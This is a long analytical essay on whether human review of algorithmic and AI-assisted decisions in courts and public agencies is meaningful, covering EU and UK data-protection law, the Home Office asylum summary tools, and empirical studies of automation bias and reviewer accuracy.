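Writers on AI often use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) define them precisely in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

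An approval requirement and a veto window can look almost identical on a screen. A program that drafts benefit refusals might send each letter only when an official clicks "approve", or it might send the letter after 48 hours unless she stops it. If she falls ill, letters awaiting approval pile up until somebody deals with them, but with the veto window, claimants receive refusals that no one has read.

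Baum and Laux divide supervisors by when they act. Some can intervene before an output takes effect, either by watching the program work or by checking a batch of decisions before the agency releases it. Others read the logs every week and adjust the program. Still others set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the program to refuse anyone with a disability. Only supervisors in the first group can become necessary to the outcome of a particular case. An official who reviews the logs may greatly improve later decisions, but she did not decide the cases she reviews.

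This taxonomy describes people's positions, not how well they fill them. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is still a gate, "however routine". An agency can therefore truthfully say that no refusal is issued without human sign-off, even if the person signing approves everything unread. An attentive supervisor with a veto may do more for claimants than someone who signs without reading.

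They also distinguish two ways of thinking with a machine. A radiologist who examines the scan herself and also sees what the software flagged forms her own judgment. A surgeon who sees the patient's organs through a digital overlay could not make the same judgment without the machine. An official who reads a transcript alongside a machine summary is like the radiologist. If she reads only the summary, she is closer to the surgeon, and her agreement with the machine is no longer an independent check.

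### Article 22, SCHUFA and Article 14

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities explained in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

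A harder problem arises when one organisation calculates a score and another takes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and the bank that received it refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been reached, SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had taken the decision. The bank did not know how the score worked.

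The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, describes automated decisions as three stages: processing the data, profiling the person and deciding. Under the ruling, profiling can itself be the decision, even when a human performs the final stage.

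The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, and how often officials follow a score does not by itself show how much they rely on it. If a benefits officer accepts 98 of 100 fraud flags, she may be deferring to the software, or she may have checked all 100 and found 98 right. The ruling concerned two separate organisations. Its reasoning seems to apply equally to an agency whose fraud unit scores claims for its own caseworkers, since the claimant's position is the same, but the Court did not have to decide that.

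Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine even when other information shows it is wrong), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

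Baum and Laux argue that lawyers often confuse the two requirements. Many read Article 22 as requiring a person who is necessary to each decision, whereas Article 14 requires a supervisor who is prepared and able to intervene. An agency can satisfy one and fail the other. Its officials might genuinely decide every case but have no means of stopping a faulty program, or they might supervise the program well but let it refuse people without an official deciding each case. It is also hard for one caseworker to do both jobs, because a person who has just approved 60 recommendations is badly placed to notice that the program has been making errors all day.

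### The British provisions

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old text did not define "solely", and LOTI points out that a recital explained it as "without any human intervention", which might suggest that any human involvement is enough to take a decision outside the rule. Under Article 22A, the test is whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the decision. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. British courts need not follow *SCHUFA*, which was decided after Brexit, but the profiling clause could lead them to a similar result.

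British law now generally permits solely automated decisions. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. These limits would cover nearly any asylum claim. For significant decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards that let the person receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

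*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published it on 31 March 2026 as a draft for consultation, so agencies should treat it as provisional. It is meant to inform a later statutory code of practice.

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved. A claimant refused by a program therefore has a right to human intervention, but a claimant refused by an official who relied heavily on the same program may not, even though the program may be just as wrong in both cases. This gives agencies a reason to describe their officials' involvement as meaningful.

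### The duty to inquire

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older rule of English administrative law might fill some of that gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones, but after an election the new council decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

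The House of Lords found his order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

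Huq argues that an authority which relies on an AI recommendation must establish whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out about the system would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output. An agency that uses software to correct spelling would need to know very little. Michigan's unemployment agency, which treated MiDAS's output as a finding of fraud, would have needed to know how often those findings were wrong.

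The main obstacle is that English courts give authorities considerable freedom to decide what to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that this decision is primarily for the authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, and failing to make a sensible inquiry is not in itself a breach. But the Court of Appeal held in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

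The administrative law scholar Paul Craig doubts that this lenient standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because information about reliability becomes central to a rational decision once the authority relies substantially on the system. Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new test, but it would probably catch only agencies that had done no serious testing. An agency that had run a small, poor trial could argue that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied with it. Craig's approach would allow a court to examine the trial itself.

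Either approach sensibly puts the burden on the authority, which can measure a model's error rate by reviewing a random sample, whereas a caseworker with 20 files cannot. Both approaches still depend on someone bringing a case, and claimants who do not know that an official used AI have no reason to ask what the authority knew about it.

### Rules for judges

The test in data protection law is mostly whether a person was involved, while rules for courts tend to specify which work machines may not take over. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe reserve judicial power to the courts and guarantee access to a human judge. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's courts adopted guidelines in September 2026 under which generative AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation. UNESCO's *Guidelines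 for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) likewise offer principles and safeguards meant to ensure that AI strengthens "human-led justice", but they do not bind any court.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on 9 October, states that AI is to "support but not replace" judicial decision-making in England and Wales. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion (Scottish Legal News, *England*). The judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled, and a steering group under the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, must assess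 new uses before they begin.

To verify a chronology, a judge has to compare its dates with the documents, not just glance at it. If she does this properly, a machine summary saves less time than it first appears to. The judiciary's pilots of summarising, transcription, document analysis and other tasks also looked at how much human checking the outputs needed. In Australia, the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines allow AI summaries but state that they are no substitute for reading or listening to the evidence when a decision calls for it (TheLawyerMag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*).

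### A signature after 40 seconds

Suppose a program recommends refusing a benefit, and an official signs the refusal 40 seconds after opening the file. Whether she made the decision depends on the file. If the only issue is whether the claimant's income exceeds the limit, and the screen lists each payment with its date and source, 40 seconds is enough to spot a payment counted twice, and she would have made the decision herself.

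An official who spends 40 seconds on a disability claim with 30 pages of medical reports can read the recommendation and little else. If the recommendation is to refuse the claim, the refusal cannot go out without her, and she may have full authority to reject the recommendation, but she lacks the information to do so. A court should treat such a refusal as solely automated unless she had already read the reports. A short review time is therefore good reason to ask what the official looked at, but it does not by itself prove that she looked at nothing.

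### Software that chooses the files

An agency receives 10,000 claims, and its software sends 1,000 of them to officials. "Our officials examine the difficult cases" may be a fair description, but readers would not know from it what happens to the other 9,000.

If the software refuses 9,000 of 10,000 claims without an official's involvement, the agency has issued 9,000 solely automated refusals, however carefully its officials treat the remaining 1,000. If it pays those 9,000 claims, the claimants have nothing to complain about, though taxpayers might object. If it only sets the order in which officials read the files, a person eventually decides every claim, but its ordering determines who waits. A four-month wait could itself be a significant effect for someone with no other income.

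To avoid such confusion, Baum and Laux propose specifying the process before asking who controls it. In their example, a self-driving car needs the driver's approval to change lanes but chooses its own route unless she objects, so she is a necessary link in lane changes but only supervises the route. Similarly, the benefits officials are necessary to the 1,000 decisions and play no part in the rest. Whoever set the threshold for sending a claim to an official has some influence over all 10,000 decisions but has considered none of them individually.

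### A judge who decides first

A judge hears the witnesses, reads the papers, concludes that the tenant should win, and then asks a model to draft the judgment. The judge seems to meet every condition for having decided the outcome.

Writing the reasons for a decision is part of judging. A judge who tries to explain a result sometimes finds that the reasons do not support it and changes her mind. If a model writes the explanation instead, it will produce a fluent defence of the result it was given, and she loses that warning. The draft may also contain a reason she never considered. If she signs it, the losing party will prepare an appeal against an argument that played no part in her decision.

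She can avoid much of this by writing down her findings and main reasons first, having the model put them in order, and deleting anything she did not rely on. Or she can write the judgment herself and use the model to check for gaps. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges in the British immigration tribunals have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which can point out evidence or submissions that a decision fails to address. It also reports that barristers and AI experts warn that current models are too unreliable to draft rulings without close monitoring. Checking for gaps is the safer use, because the judge can dismiss an unhelpful comment in a minute, while an invented reason in a signed judgment may cause someone to lose their case.

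### The Home Office asylum tools

An official who reads only a machine summary will not see any fact the model left out, even if she has authority, legal training and plenty of time. The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews is the best-documented test of this problem.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used AI summaries in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and another 15 worked without them each time. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) per transcript reviewed, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, and none of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

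These results are weaker than they look. Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore does not show what caseworkers do with a bad summary, which is the main risk. Caseworkers also reported their own times, and people often do not notice what has influenced them. Only 26 users answered the survey, and about six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries. Some also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

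The companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, saved caseworkers an average of 37 minutes per case in finding information about the claimant's country. In a survey of 39 users, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the official country notes accurately, but the evaluation did not measure its accuracy.

The summarising tool went live on 27 April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 of its summaries between April and July, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 summaries checked a second time, 30 failed again, or about 15 per cent of the original sample. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, though the specialists may have applied a different standard.

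Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 summaries, an estimate based on the average monthly caseload, because the Home Office has not published the number. The 203 summaries they checked are enough for a rough error rate if they were chosen at random. The more serious problem is that nobody removes the bad summaries in live use, whereas in the pilot a specialist read every summary before it reached a caseworker.

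The marking scheme may also miss the errors that matter most. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the scheme, drawing on a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request. A summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. A summary that correctly reports a claimant's journey but omits the threat that made her flee could therefore pass, unless the specialist finds it unhelpful because of the omission.

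The claimant would be the person most likely to notice an error in the AI summary. She may correct the record of her interview, but she does not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell her that it used AI. Caseworkers can report faults to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson set out the legal case against the tools. Open Rights Group commissioned this legal opinion and published it before the rollout. The barristers first argue that caseworkers have a duty to consider all the material facts, and that the tools may filter some of them out. They found no adequate account of how the Home Office had measured accuracy, and serious signs that it was not following the government's AI Playbook, which calls for "meaningful human control at the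 right stage". The Electronic Immigration Network reported their conclusion that aspects of the practice were likely to be unlawful, particularly the failure to inform claimants.

A campaign group commissioned this opinion, and it is not a judgment, but its argument about material facts is strong. Under the law on public consultations, Pinsent Masons notes, officials need not read all of the thousands of responses, but an AI summary they rely on must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. The standard should be at least as high for an asylum interview, which records one person's account and where a single omitted sentence can decide the claim.

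The government says nobody relies on the summary alone. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. In October a Home Office spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The department also promised to publish updated evaluations (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)).

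If caseworkers follow that rule, they remain the decision-makers, and a poor summary will mostly waste their time. Illingworth doubts that they follow it, because the 23 minutes saved were minutes spent reviewing transcripts. This objection is good but not conclusive. The evaluation describes the tool as a way to refamiliarise caseworkers with a case, and someone who has already read a transcript can reasonably use a summary to refresh her memory. A summary may also help her navigate 50 pages faster. But some caseworkers may have read less, and the evaluation did not report how much of each transcript they read.

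Open Rights Group adds that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript, and that a human signature does not fix the problem of a tool shaping what the human reads. The group is right about caseworkers who read only the summary. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript can correct an omission even if she has no duty to check, provided she does not rely on the summary to decide which passages matter.

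The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, Bot Mutiny reports. The inspector had already found in 2025 that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. Inspectors could go further than the pilot by giving caseworkers summaries that omit a material fact and counting how many find it in the transcript.

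## Whether human review corrects the machine

The Home Office's defence of its asylum tools assumes that a caseworker who reads the evidence will notice when the software is wrong. Most rules that require a person to check a machine's output rest on the same assumption. The argument for human review has four premises:

1. The reviewer can detect the machine's errors from the file.
2. She looks at the parts of the file that would reveal them.
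3. She acts on what she finds.
4. She fixes more errors than she adds.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out similar conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their account, error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether interventions work. They also warn that oversight can introduce new errors.

Modest failures at each stage of review add up. If 80 per cent of errors can be detected from the file, and the reviewer notices 70 per cent of those and acts on 90 per cent of what she notices, she corrects only about half of all the machine's errors. Whether her review is worthwhile then depends on how many correct outputs she overturns.

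Most of the evidence predates 2025 and concerns risk scores, many of them used in American criminal courts. The first large field experiment in which judges used a language model dates from 2026.

### Errors the file reveals

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what reviewers can do when they have the original records. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. The fault caused the program to read some inputs as zero and display wrong scores, though most were only slightly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

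The workers often recognised when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigations of underrated reports led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations.

Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate reports at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of these reports, and 57 per cent of those that were there only because of the fault. Lower on the scale, they hardly corrected overstated scores at all. A family that is needlessly investigated is in much the same position as a claimant whom software wrongly flags for fraud, so the study is less reassuring for benefit claims than its title suggests.

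De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the call and open the underlying records, where the data were correct, and because they had done the job before the score existed. The study could not test these explanations. If they are right, an official who sees only a score or a machine summary would do worse, and an official who has never worked without the software might too.

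Reviewers cannot find some errors by reading the file. They can spot a duplicate in a list of payments, but no document shows whether a defendant will return to court. A judge who disagrees with a risk score therefore has nothing to check it against, although she may know something that the score leaves out.

Designers can make errors easier to find. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts ask the county court for default judgments, rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice a defect. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for this work using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). For each legal requirement, the model first extracts quotations from the file. The program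 discards any quotation it cannot find in the original documents, and the model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" based on the rest. The reviewer can open the page with the quoted passage highlighted.

Such a link lets a reviewer spot a misread date in seconds. It is less useful when the model has overlooked a page, because the reviewer has no link to that page.

Judges can also choose tasks where they would recognise an error. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, a language model assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in its use. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course. Around 60 per cent of queries were requests for information about laws, procedures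 or legal concepts, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT asked fewer open-ended legal questions and used it more for editing and summarising. A judge can check an edited paragraph against her own draft, but she has to look up a precedent to find out whether the model invented it.

### Whether reviewers look

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. Officials make an error of omission when they pay an ineligible claimant because the software raised no alert. They make an error of commission when they refuse a claimant because the software flagged her, even though the payslips in the file show that she qualifies.

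*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which both experts and laypeople showed automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. London police officers who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a model's output did not help people judge it and sometimes made them trust a wrong recommendation more.

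Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias in decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Two experiments with citizens and a third with 1,345 civil servants found no evidence of automation bias. But the experiments compared trust in the algorithm with trust in the expert, so people who followed both too readily would have shown no difference. The result does not establish that officials catch a machine's errors.

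*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, judges' use of one score declined over time. This is good evidence about risk scores, but it may not apply to machine summaries. A bail judge has to form a view of the defendant anyway and can ignore the score without extra work, whereas an official who ignores a summary has to read the transcript.

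The Los Angeles experiment comes closer to that situation. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 real cases, some with the assistant and some without. Those who had it caught most of its mistakes. Students without it did slightly better on the items the assistant got wrong, so it misled a few people who would otherwise have answered correctly.

These students had up to ten minutes per case. The court's research attorneys average about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. The students may therefore have done better than an overworked court would with the same tool, although experienced staff might also spot errors faster.

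### Whether reviewers act on what they find

Judges readily depart from risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of how such a score affects judges. At a first hearing, the judge either releases a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

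In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge was more lenient | 195 | 162 |
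| Judge was harsher | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 70% | 76% |

The judges overrode 24 per cent of the recommendations they saw, but their decisions also differed from 30 per cent of the recommendations they did not see. Showing them the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points, so they mostly decided as they would have done anyway. The override rate alone therefore does not establish that they studied each recommendation and rejected the bad ones.

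Stevenson and Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify convicted people whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its recommendations. Departures linked to age, marital status or employment tended to be lenient, but judges gave Black people longer sentences than the score implied. The racial gap may reflect bias, though judges also see information missing from the data. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider more than the risk of reoffending, so a departure from the score is not necessarily an error.

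A reviewer may also accept the machine's advice for some people and reject it for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice when it matches a stereotype "selective adherence". In their second experiment, which varied a teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This was true whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

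The civil servants in the third experiment did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal. Selective adherence is hard to detect in an agency's overall figures, because an official who overrides 10 per cent of fraud flags could be doing so almost entirely for people from one ethnic group.

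### Errors fixed and errors added

A reviewer who corrects some of the machine's errors can still make matters worse by overturning outputs that were right. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose an official reviews 10,000 claims, corrects half of the wrong outputs and overturns 5 per cent of the right ones.

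| | Machine wrong in 13% of cases | Machine wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,300 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 650 | 100 |
| Errors added | 435 | 490 |
| Errors after review | 1,085 | 590 |

The official reduces the errors of the less accurate system but nearly triples those of the more accurate one. An agency that upgrades its software should therefore test human review again, because the same reviewers may now add more errors than they correct.

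Many studies compare people who receive machine advice with people who do not, which shows whether the advice helps the person. To find out whether the person corrects the machine, researchers also have to compare people who receive the advice with the machine alone. Three studies allow both comparisons.

| Study | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen: predicting reoffending | Least accurate | Most accurate | In between |
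| Dane County: judges setting bail | About as accurate as both together | More needless cash bail | No significant improvement on the judge alone |
| Los Angeles: law students checking default judgments | 88% correct | 93% correct | 94% correct |

Green and Chen's 2019 experiments gave people a risk score and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people predicted more accurately with the score than without it, but less accurately than the score alone. Their departures from the score therefore added more errors than they removed. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In a related experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases.

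The result was different in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between judges who saw the recommendation and judges who did not. Nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomly assigning which cases include the score gets round part of this problem. Suppose judges see the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and grant signature bonds to 700 defendants in each group. If 560 of those 700 stay out of trouble in the group without the score and 580 in the group with it, the score has helped. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave on a signature bond, so about 20 more of them received cash bail needlessly in the group without the score.

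The judges imposed needless cash bail less often than the recommendation alone would have, so by that measure human review protected defendants. Whether the judges did better overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. For missed hearings, the judges were clearly preferable only if needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing after a signature bond. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

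The trial may understate the effect of the score, since a judge who sees it in half of her cases can learn roughly how it works and use that knowledge in the rest. It also covers one county, and the interim data include only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

Averages can hide large differences between reviewers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared 62 judges who could override a risk score, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm. Those who did better were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. This explanation of the difference is tentative because the sample was small, but an agency could use the same approach to find out which of its officials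 improve on its software.

The Los Angeles percentages in the table are averages across the seven legal requirements. The assistant improved the students' accuracy by about 5 percentage points and cut their time on each requirement by about a quarter. The students improved the assistant's accuracy by only about 1 point, which Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from the assistant correcting the students.

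Accuracy also does not show which kinds of error changed. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the assistant, students caught 17 of 18 requests that exceeded what the company had originally claimed, compared with 11 without it. But of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, they caught nine with the assistant and eight without it. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helps with the most serious defects.

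The Pakistani trial measured output more than accuracy. In a district where a typical share of judges had JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and written judgments scored a little higher on a measure of quality. Mehmood and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that faster work did not reduce quality. But appeals reveal only the errors that somebody challenges, so the results do not show how many of JudgeGPT's mistakes the judges caught.

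### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to be free to override the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the intended protection. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials, and then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

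Green's more distinctive argument is that policies requiring human review do harm themselves. If everyone believes that an official will catch the errors, an agency can keep using software that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the COMPAS risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

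Oversight rules can also shift blame to the people with the least control over the system. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can credit the software for successes and blame caseworkers for failures. Gaube and colleagues are also concerned that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

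Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it in a high-stakes decision. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, considering how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If officials are to supervise the algorithm, the agency would also have to test whether they can, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The agency would keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm after its introduction.

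Green's claim about people's abilities now looks too broad. He had acknowledged the Allegheny findings as an exception, and the Los Angeles students caught most of a language model's errors when they could check its quotations. But the students' success supports his proposal. The researchers tested the assistant before the court relied on it, and the next step under Green's scheme would be a trial in which the court's own staff spend their usual four minutes on each case.

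His point about responsibility does not depend on the experiments. Even an excellent reviewer of individual cases cannot correct an unlawful rule such as Robodebt's income averaging.

### Compared with officials working alone

Coglianese and Lai start from the weaknesses of the people software would replace. Officials get tired, forget things, notice evidence that confirms what they already believe, and treat people differently because of race or sex. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that judges' sentences vary with a defendant's race and that disability benefit decisions differ markedly between officials. Adding a colleague may not help, because groups tend to exaggerate a bias their members share.

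This list shows that officials make mistakes, but not how often they make them in a particular kind of case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted a default judgment. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10 per cent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have corrected first.

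The audit also shows why the choice of human baseline matters. In the experiment, students without the assistant rejected 73 per cent of the cases with the most serious defects. The court rejected none of the six such cases in a random sample of 92 requests. The students had a checklist and more time, so the assistant looks less useful when compared with them than with the court's actual practice.

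Other research suggests that judges use less information than they think. In a bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule based on two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. A model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it left out their inconsistencies.

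That finding seems to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judges did better than the recommendation, but the two studies tested different tools. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model for their simulation, while the Wisconsin court used a simple formula with a fairly harsh threshold for cash bail. The studies also handled missing outcomes differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the range of results compatible with what they observed instead of estimating the missing outcomes. Neither study shows that judges in general are better or worse than algorithms.

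Green's argument is partly compatible with Coglianese and Lai's, because officials may be poor at correcting a program that still makes fewer mistakes than they would alone. Both sides could accept automating a check of income against a fixed limit, since Green allows mainly or solely automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

Green disagrees with Coglianese and Lai about decisions that need more judgment, such as asylum claims. Green would leave these to people unless rigorous research showed that a tool improved their decisions. Coglianese and Lai would ask whether the tool does better than current officials, whose failings could justify using an imperfect tool. That comparison is hard to make for asylum claims because there is often no agreed right outcome, so the choice depends largely on who has to prove their case. The agency should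 bear the burden of proof because it can test a tool before using it.

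## Proof that a human decided: indicators and case records

An agency that tested its officials thoroughly before introducing a tool may still be unable to tell a claimant, a year later, whether anyone read her file. Organisations usually answer such questions with an assurance. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research for the British government in which 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. In the same research, 67 per cent reported significant checking and only 2 per cent reported no oversight, but few organisations would admit to not checking.

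In 2019 Binns and Gallo, two advisers at the British regulator, explored in *Automated Decision Making* how organisations can make human review meaningful. They advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

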